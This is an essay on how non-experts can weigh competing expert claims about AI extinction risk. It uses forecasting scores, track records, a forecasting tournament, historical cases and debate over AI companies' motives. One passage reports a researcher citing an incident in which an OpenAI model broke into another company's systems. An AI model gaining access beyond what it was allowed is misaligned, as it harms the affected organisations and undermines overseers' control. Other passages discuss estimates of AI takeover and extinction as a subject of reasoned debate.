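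Yudkowsky responded to complaints of this kind in *Hero Licensing* (2017), an imaginary conversation set in 2010. In it, he is about to write a work of Harry Potter fan fiction that he thinks could become one of the most popular ever. A character named Pat Modesto indignantly asks what entitles him to expect this, given how many people write such stories and how few succeed. Yudkowsky answers that he has looked at the details, including what he knows about writing and what existing stories lack. He comes to suspect that Pat thinks people need a licence, in the form of recognised status, before attempting anything important, and that Pat is not really interested in the probability. Yudkowsky presents the dialogue as relevant to his AI work too.

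The story did become extremely popular, but one success that Yudkowsky chose to write about afterwards is weak evidence for his method. His reply convincingly answers people who think he should not have worked on AI without permission, but it is less useful to a stranger deciding how much to believe him. Yudkowsky can rely on details he has examined, but the stranger often hasn't examined them and couldn't judge them. The stranger then has only his word that he has looked at the details, and many people who are wrong would say the same.

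Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, took nearly the opposite position in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argued that people should adopt the view that an idealised consensus of experts would hold, even if their own reasoning leads elsewhere. He starts with two friends who are equally good at arithmetic but get different answers when they split a restaurant bill. Neither should favour an answer merely because it is their own. If one friend is known to be better, the other should move further towards that friend's answer. On most questions, thousands of people are at least as well placed to judge as you are, so your own view should count as one opinion among many.

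Lewis goes further than Huemer, who would have novices suspend judgement when experts disagree. Lewis would have them estimate where the weight of informed opinion lies. But if everyone defers, nobody contributes independent evidence, and the consensus becomes one guru's view repeated by followers. Lewis therefore recommends keeping two credences, one based on the arguments alone and one that takes account of everyone else's judgement. On this view, people should keep forming and sharing the first but act on the second.

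Yudkowsky's main objection, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), is that whole professions can be wrong when nobody inside them gains by correcting a mistake. This does happen, but an outsider who suspects it needs evidence about the particular profession, and finding a mistake that its members have overlooked usually takes much expertise. Lewis's rule is the better starting point for someone who has failed the tests in the previous section.

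The harder problem with the rule is deciding whose consensus to use. Machine learning researchers, safety researchers and people with good records in forecasting tournaments are all plausible choices, and their typical estimates differ. But no broad survey has found a median expert estimate close to LeCun's or to Yudkowsky's, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives as more than 95 percent. If credentials indicate that other experts agree with someone, as Goldman holds, then Yudkowsky's lack of a degree hardly matters for his claim that the risk is serious, because many experts agree with it. Very few share his near certainty, so a novice who accepts that part is relying on his arguments or on his word.

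## Weighing a record of past predictions

A novice who has only Yudkowsky's or LeCun's word to go on can still ask how often that person has been right before. A track record compares someone's claims with what happened, whereas credentials show what examiners once thought of them. People often judge track records badly because they remember an expert's most striking success or failure and forget the rest.

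To weigh a record of predictions properly, an evaluator has to list everything the person predicted about the subject, including the dull predictions, with the date and the confidence they expressed. The evaluator then judges how each prediction turned out by a standard that seemed fair before anyone knew the answer, scores the predictions, and compares the result with how other people did on the same questions.

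### The Brier score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

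Suppose Olsen gives a 99 percent probability that the town's bridge will fail its next inspection, and Marsh gives 10 percent. If the bridge passes, the squared error is 0.98 for Olsen's forecast and 0.01 for Marsh's.

| Forecast | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

When forecasts are penalized by the square of their error, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain, and says so, can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying that rain is certain would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and saying 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

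Scores on different questions are hard to compare. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by giving a 1 percent chance of rain every day in a desert. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) compares the best AI system with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, on one set of questions from prediction markets. It reports a score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the AI system, where lower is better. Someone would get about the same score as the superforecasters by giving 80 percent to everything that happened and 20 percent to everything that didn't. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

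A single confident mistake can be stronger evidence about a forecaster than a single success. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 95 percent chance, they happen 95 percent of the time. Suppose an expert is either well calibrated or so overconfident that their "95 percent" claims come true only 60 percent of the time. A miss is eight times as likely from the overconfident expert (40 percent against 5), while a hit is only about 1.6 times as likely from the calibrated one, so it would take five hits to make up for one miss.

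### Predictions that novices can check

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, but he questions how novices who can't judge answers to a field's questions could know which of an expert's past answers were right.

His solution is that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only have guessed whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some special knowledge or method, without understanding what it is. A car owner can likewise see that the engine runs again after the mechanic's repair.

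Goldman adds that many of these questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. A doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. A random guess on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, but a random guess at the day of the year when an eclipse will occur has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A few verified experts can also help a novice identify others, since the people they train or recommend probably have similar knowledge. But Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn the records of the experts they are judging. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the court to investigate an expert witness.

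Scoring past predictions works badly for AI extinction risk. Nobody will be left to score a prediction of extinction that comes true, and if humanity survives the century, a person who gave extinction a 10 percent chance will receive a Brier penalty of only 0.01. Readers therefore have to rely on people's predictions about other things and decide how similar those things are to extinction.

### How good records mislead

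Even a complete set of public records can lead people to trust the wrong experts. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The possible answers are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once, revises their opinion with some random error, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see how accurate everyone else's predictions have been. Scientists differ in how much they rely on their own tosses rather than the opinions of others, and they consult only colleagues with good records. The most selective consult the top 5 percent, and the least selective consult the top half.

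Huang compared this community with one in which scientists used only their own tosses, and averaged the results of 600 runs of 100 rounds. Consulting the best performers made the scientists' beliefs less accurate. It also weakened the link between how much the community trusted a scientist and how accurate that scientist was.

In the first few rounds, some scientists have good records by luck. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes much the same thing. Later tosses then can't show who is better, because luck easily hides the small differences between their scores. For example, if the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, someone who always predicts 70 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.2100, and someone who always predicts 72 percent will have 0.2104.

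Beliefs became much more accurate when the scientists ignored one another's records for the first 50 tosses, but only slightly more accurate when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Huang also discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists do learn to rely on the most reliable colleagues, partly because they change whom they consult much more slowly.

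These are simulations with a coin, so they can't show how often real communities go wrong this way. But they suggest asking how long a person's record is and whether they reached their predictions independently. An expert famous for one spectacular forecast may have been lucky. If a thousand commentators each make a bold prediction with a 1 percent chance of coming true, about ten will be right.

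### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2022, Yudkowsky began to write publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel took the risk seriously and put it in the low to middle single digits, in percent, for this century. But he argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimate more than to that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He gave these examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident claims:

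- In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small team that finds a few deep insights and, with little computing power, writes a program able to improve itself. The program then transforms the world very quickly.
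- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, on the strength of arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.
- In 2016 he gave a prominent place to "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI from a theorem about rational choice. Critics have since argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how AI systems will behave.

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

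Garfinkel acknowledged that only the first two predictions had clearly failed. On the third, vast amounts of computing power and data turned out to be central to AI progress, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end. The last two examples count against Yudkowsky only if Garfinkel is right about the quality of the arguments. That makes them of little use to a novice, since a reader who could judge the arguments would have less need of a track record.

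Even the clear failures are hard to score, because Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to them. If he was 90 percent confident in his forecast for 2005 to 2020, its Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.81, but if he was 60 percent confident, it is 0.36.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successful predictions. This defence is reasonable for readers who have already heard about the successes, but the list could easily mislead anyone else. Even a perfectly calibrated person gets some predictions wrong, and a critic who publishes only those can mislead readers in the same way as the campaigner who publishes only the alarming analysis of a safe bridge.

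The first two examples are still informative. Fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and building AI was the institute's original aim, so Garfinkel did not have to search through thousands of stray remarks to find them. The nanotechnology prediction also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. In both cases he expected a new technology to destroy humanity soon and was far more confident of this than most people. His age at the time weakens the comparison. The examples are still fair evidence that he tends to be overconfident about dramatic technological change, but they are little evidence of how accurate he is overall.

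The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called him one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. Ngo wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions had never made any big claims, largely because they had not come up with the early insights. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so originality matters more than calibration.

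Ngo also pointed out that some people state the probability their own reasoning suggests, while others state one they have already adjusted towards what everyone else thinks. Gregory Lewis recommended keeping these two credences apart. Comparing records favours people who state the adjusted one, and if everyone then defers to them, they are deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Huang's model gives this worry some support.

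Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether his probability estimates deserve unusual weight. He didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is innovative, but he wrote that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 percent or 99 percent.

Another commenter showed how much this can affect a decision. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone should believe that preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, while someone who puts the chance at 50 percent should believe it matters in half of them. Ngo answered that he would correct Yudkowsky's general outlook for overconfidence and then let it influence the decisions that matter most under that outlook, rather than adopt anyone's numbers one question at a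 time.

Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him, so Ngo's advice helps someone choosing what to read, but it does not help someone who wants a probability, because Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky's figure is too high. Ngo's best evidence for Yudkowsky's record was that the effective altruism movement had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over a decade. But many people in the movement had read Yudkowsky, so their agreement is not independent of him, and it is not the same as a prediction coming true.

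Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly defended its conclusion about how much to defer. He added that pioneers may adopt a belief before the evidence is in partly because they are too confident. Whether the list is evidence doesn't depend on whether it was fair to publish it. A reader who finds it persuasive should go through the critics' records in the same way, including the psychologist Steven Pinker's past statements on AI.

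### A tournament on extinction

If accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to forecasts of human extinction, people with proven records should give the best estimates of that risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 partly to find out. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

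In the table below, the figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the figures for AI come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert |
|---|---|---|
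| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

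Both groups' estimates call for caution. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. People who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to join and to stay. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and nobody has tested them on anything as distant as 2100.

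Very small probabilities are also hard to state. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The effect is probably smaller among experienced forecasters, but nobody had measured it. The Brier score also barely distinguishes such forecasts. If AI does not cause extinction, a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009 and one of 0.38 percent scores 0.00001.

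By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts had been almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

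The equal scores overall conceal large differences on particular subjects. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
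| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we score the last row as a simple yes-or-no forecast, it cost the superforecasters 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. AI experts had also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters had, but there it made their forecasts more accurate. Their better results may therefore be partly due to a general optimism among specialists about technology in their own field.

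The AI results still give superforecasters a reason to raise their 0.38 percent estimate of the risk of extinction. Their forecast more than quadrupled when the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to do what humans can, or to transform the economy, would arrive by 2070. AI has progressed much faster than they expected, which makes that assumption more likely. By their own reasoning, their estimate should now be higher, perhaps above 1.5 percent if they accept the assumption. That is closer to the experts' 3 percent but far from Yudkowsky's 95 percent.

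Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of extinction and other long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is likely because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about the near future. When two groups make nearly the same predictions, the outcomes have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and cannot show which group to trust. The result therefore does not show that both groups are equally good judges of extinction risk.

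However, the participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. This is weak evidence, because someone can know what other forecasters think without knowing what will happen.

People with excellent records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a small group with outstanding results in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is for human extinction, which a takeover might not cause, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they probably reflect a large disagreement.

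In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions are more useful than a general record of accuracy because the two sides are likely to react differently to the answers.

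### Louis de Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

A bad record can also make people doubt a claim that is true. In 1984 Louis de Branges, a mathematician at Purdue University in Indiana, announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. It concerns functions that can be written as

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

and that never take the same value twice for complex numbers z of size less than 1. The conjecture is that the size of each coefficient aₙ is at most n. Ludwig Bieberbach had proved this for the second coefficient, and others had reached the sixth. De Branges said he had proved it for all of them.

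De Branges's colleagues had reason to be sceptical. According to BookOfProofs' *Person: De Bourcia, Louis de Branges*, in 1964 he had published an incorrect proof of another famous problem, the invariant subspace conjecture, and he made many other mistakes during his career. The new manuscript was very long and contained some minor errors.

Checking settled the matter within months. De Branges and his Purdue colleague Walter Gautschi used a computer to test some of the inequalities the proof depended on. The test could have exposed a false inequality, though it could not prove the conjecture for every coefficient. De Branges then spent April to June 1984 in Leningrad, where a seminar of specialists checked the argument. In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, he thanks them for confirming it and mentions that one member, E. G. Emel'ianov, had spent three weeks before the visit presenting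 an earlier de Branges paper to the group.

Members of the seminar circulated a shorter version of de Branges's proof, and FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) published a simplified one. Around 1990 a Stanford student, Lenard Weinstein, found a four-page proof that used only straightforward calculus, according to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021). By then, readers could check the result without trusting de Branges or reading his version.

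De Branges's record mattered little after the checking. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that one in twenty big proofs from someone with his history is correct, compared with one in two from a more careful mathematician. Suppose also that a correct proof always passes a seminar of this kind, while a wrong one passes 1 percent of the time. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 100. It raises the probability that the proof is correct from 5 to 84 percent for de Branges, and from 50 to 99 percent for the careful mathematician. After the proof passes a second independent check of the same quality, both probabilities are above 99 percent.

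The doubters could reasonably begin at 5 percent, and would have been mistaken only if they had stayed there. But a bad record often keeps an argument from being checked, because specialists have limited time and spend it on authors they expect to be right. De Branges later claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis as well. In *The Strange Case of Louis de Branges* (London Review of Books, 2004), Karl Sabbagh described speaking to about twenty of the mathematicians most likely to prove the hypothesis, who were desperate to see one another's work but not de Branges's. Sabbagh found no evidence that any mathematician had read de Branges's paper.

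Most mathematicians doubted the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its author's record gave them good reason to. But nobody had read the paper, so nobody had found an error in it, and he had already been right once when his colleagues expected him to be wrong. Even a 1 percent chance that the proof was correct might have justified a few weeks of one specialist's time, though not the time of the whole profession.

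## Weighing motives and character

Mathematicians doubted Louis de Branges because he had made mistakes, and they could do so without thinking he was lying. Attacks on a speaker's motives or character raise other doubts, which are easy to confuse with one another. "Don't listen to Dana" may mean that Dana would lie about the town's water, that selling filters has distorted her judgement without her noticing, or only that she is unpleasant.

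If Dana might lie, Paul shouldn't rely on any figure he can't check. If her judgement is distorted, her figures are probably genuine, but she may have overlooked reassuring ones. He should look for those. If she is merely rude, her rudeness isn't evidence about the water.

### Honesty where nobody can check

Hardwig, who had argued that even experts depend on other experts, turned to honesty in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). In Kappel's reconstruction of the argument in *Believing on Trust* (2014), researchers who work in teams have to assume that their colleagues were competent, careful and truthful. Hardwig asked whether anything besides good character could guarantee this. He thought self-interest could not, because colleagues catch cheats too rarely, and he doubted that the safeguards in science would stop most fraud. He concluded that scientists have "no alternative to trust",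 including trust in one another's character.

A small chance that a source is dishonest can greatly weaken strong evidence. Suppose an engineer measures the rust inside a bridge, where nobody else can easily look. An honest engineer reports dangerous rust 90 percent of the time when it is there and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 18. A dishonest engineer who wants the repair contract reports dangerous rust whether or not it is there.

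| Chance that the engineer is dishonest | Likelihood ratio of the report | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 67% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 30% |

A 5 percent chance of dishonesty cuts the ratio almost in half. But if a second engineer can drill into the steel and measure it again, the first engineer's honesty soon stops mattering.

Some philosophers, including Goldman, find Hardwig too pessimistic about this. On Kappel's own account, trust can produce knowledge if the hearer tends to pick reliable sources and would react to strong signs that a source is unreliable. Someone who refuses to hear anything against a speaker's honesty because they consider it ad hominem fails the second condition.

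### What a court may hear about a witness

The United States Federal Rules of Evidence treat honesty differently from the rest of a person's character. Rule 404 generally bars evidence of character when its purpose is to show that someone acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, a lawyer usually can't prove that a driver ran a red light by showing that the driver is reckless. The main exception for witnesses concerns truthfulness.

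Under Rule 608, the other side may call someone to testify that a witness has a reputation for lying, or that they consider the witness untruthful. The judge may also let a lawyer ask the witness about acts that bear on honesty, such as a false statement on a job application. If the witness denies the act, the lawyer normally can't bring in other evidence to prove it.

Rule 609 deals with criminal convictions. If the crime involved a dishonest act or a false statement, as perjury and fraud do, the court must admit the conviction, however light the possible punishment. For other serious crimes, the judge weighs how much the conviction reveals about the witness's credibility against how unfairly it might prejudice the jury, and applies a stricter test when the witness is the accused. Courts rarely admit convictions more than ten years old. If Dana testified about the water, the court would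 admit a recent conviction for fraud but not her quarrels with the neighbours.

A witness's interest falls under a separate doctrine. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to show that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same prison gang, whose members were sworn to lie for one another. The Court described bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", so a lawyer can raise it without accusing the witness of lying.

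These rules partly serve purposes that a private reader doesn't share, such as keeping trials short and preventing juries from punishing someone for being a bad person. They may also be based on an overestimate of how consistent people's honesty is. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted their behaviour in another. A past lie is therefore better evidence about a person's current claim if it was about the same subject and told for a similar reward.

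### Fisher on smoking and cancer

R. A. Fisher, who devised much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomised experiments, argued in his last years that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, a British industry body.

Fisher had arguments, though. Studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers, but nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke, so some other difference between smokers and non-smokers might explain it. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer. In 1958 he cited German data in which 33 of 51 pairs of identical twins had the same smoking habits, compared with 11 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking. He also cited a 1950 study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford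 Hill in which hospital patients who smoked were, oddly, less likely to say they inhaled if they had lung cancer (61.6 percent) than if they had other diseases (67.2 percent).

Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959) without needing to mention Fisher's fees. They asked how common such a gene would have to be. Let a be the share of smokers who carry it, b the share of non-smokers who carry it, and k the number of times by which it multiplies a person's risk of cancer. If smoking itself does nothing, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

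[1 + a(k − 1)] / [1 + b(k − 1)]

However dangerous a gene is, if it is more common among smokers, it can't make lung cancer more than a/b times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, where a is the share of smokers who carry it and b is the share of non-smokers who do. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry the gene, the limit is 5. A gene that multiplies the risk by 20 would then make lung cancer 3.6 times as common among smokers, and one that multiplies it by 1,000 would make it just under 5 times as common.

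The actual figure was about 9 for all cigarette smokers and at least 60 for people who smoked two packs a day. The gene would therefore have to be at least 9 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and at least 60 times as common among the heaviest smokers. If more than 1.7 percent of non-smokers carried it, it couldn't explain the figure of 60 even if every heavy smoker had it. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found any such characteristic "despite diligent search". The twin data showed that genes have some influence on smoking, which is a much weaker claim. Later, larger studies did not confirm the result about inhaling.

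Friends and critics later disagreed about Fisher's motives. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, in their 1963 memoir of him for the Royal Society, thought that anyone who suspected the money had influenced him misjudged him. They attributed his position to his dislike of puritanical tendencies and perhaps the comfort he found in tobacco. Paul Stolley, in *When Genius Errs* (1991), wrote that Fisher had been unwilling to examine all the available data, and that the consultancy, his smoking and his personal quarrels may have influenced him.

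Fisher's reputation for a bad temper was irrelevant. Nothing suggests that he invented data. The serious doubt is whether he chose his evidence fairly, and someone who knew about his consultancy in 1958 had good reason to look for the studies he left out. But a reader who knew only about the consultancy could not have said what was wrong with the gene hypothesis. Cornfield's inequality is an answer to that hypothesis whether Fisher was corrupt or sincere.

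### How attacks on motive change belief

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018) reports two experiments in which 439 college students and 199 other adults read scientific claims and rated their attitudes to them. Some claims came with criticism of the research behind them, some with an attack on the scientist, and some with both.

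An allegation that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as criticism of the evidence or an allegation of fraud did. Criticizing the scientist's education or alleging a reputation for sloppy work had little effect.

A personal attack can reasonably lower belief in a claim as much as criticism of the evidence does. If a claim rests on one study, readers should return to roughly their earlier credence whether they learn that the study was badly designed or that its author made up the data. But conflict of interest lowered participants' belief as much as fraud did, which is harder to justify. A scientist with a financial stake may still have run a good experiment, so the study should keep some of its weight. Participants also seem to have paid too little attention to sloppiness, which makes a result less reliable whatever the scientist's motives. If other readers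 react the same way, pointing to a conflict of interest is more persuasive than the facts usually justify.

### Whether AI companies' warnings are marketing

People who reject warnings of extinction often say that AI companies promote the fear for profit. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), a Czech report, gives the two usual versions of this claim, which are that companies want to stand out from competitors and that they want to influence new regulation in their favour. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the possibility that the warnings are hype to attract investment. Lennard adds that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI already does, at a time when opposition to data centres is growing. That may be true, but the danger could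 be real even if talking about it is convenient for the executives.

One can test a claim about motives by asking what each motive would lead people to do.

| What to look at | Marketing | Favourable regulation | Sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Calmer than public statements | Calmer than public statements | At least as worried |
| When the warnings began | After there was a product to sell | When lawmakers were considering rules | Possibly before the company existed |
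| What the companies ask for | Nothing that would reduce sales | Rules that burden rivals more | Limits that would also cost them money |
| Who gives the warnings | People with a stake in the companies | People with a stake in the companies | Also people with no stake |

The evidence on private conversation comes mostly from insiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that more senior people in the field usually express more concern (Computertrends). If the speakers are truthful, both statements fit sincere fear better than marketing.

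The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence about motive. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise then. But *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) points out that the warnings of September 2026 came as OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

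In September 2026, several chief executives called for AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that on 14 September the Nasdaq index fell 0.6 percent, while the chipmakers Nvidia fell 3.4 percent and Micron 5.3 percent. Investors apparently expected a slowdown to reduce spending on AI, which would be a surprising effect if the calls were advertising. However, this is only one day of trading, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have publicly traded shares. A company could also gain customers by describing its product as dangerously powerful, even if calls for a slowdown hurt its suppliers.

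The companies' requests are weak evidence of whether they are sincerely afraid or want favourable regulation. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed independent safety evaluators and common standards, and that Altman has joined the calls for caution after earlier arguing that regulation would hinder AI companies. Someone who feared extinction might well ask for evaluators, but so might a large company that could afford them more easily than its smaller rivals. A general slowdown could also help the leading companies keep their lead. A request that would remove that lead, such as a limit only on the largest developers, would be better evidence of sincerity.

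The charge that warnings about AI are a sales tactic is weakest when we look at who gives them. Bengio is a university researcher, Hinton left Google in 2023, and Yudkowsky wants AI companies to stop building the systems he warns about altogether. Yudkowsky was also giving his warnings years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A desire to sell AI products doesn't explain why these three believe what they say.

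Marketing alone is therefore a poor explanation for the warnings, but companies can still use their staff's sincere fears for marketing. A reader who suspects this can treat the companies' own statements as almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. But as with Dana's filters, neither motive makes a warning evidence of safety.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on the social network X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. More than 100 million people saw the posts.

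The accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said that the companies' safety work is inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it is fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger continue because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe.

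The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists had hardly questioned where these claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith but objected to their evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon cited an incident in which an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems. Ball answered that anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge. He added that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent.

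Others questioned Coxon's motives. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds work on AI risk, that well-known campaigners shared his announcement within 15 minutes, and that he had arranged an exclusive interview with the Wall Street Journal. It quotes a critic who suspected a well-funded publicity campaign. Critics also brought up his links to effective altruists and rationalists. Coxon said on television that he had not worked with any third party. Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves his claims.

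The usual reply is that Coxon gave up money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He also left a well-paid industry.

Economists call an action like this a costly signal. Anyone can say they are afraid, so the words alone show little. Giving up shares is better evidence, because someone pretending would usually want to keep them. US evidence law uses similar reasoning in Rule 804(b)(3), which lets a court hear an absent person's statement if it was so contrary to their interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

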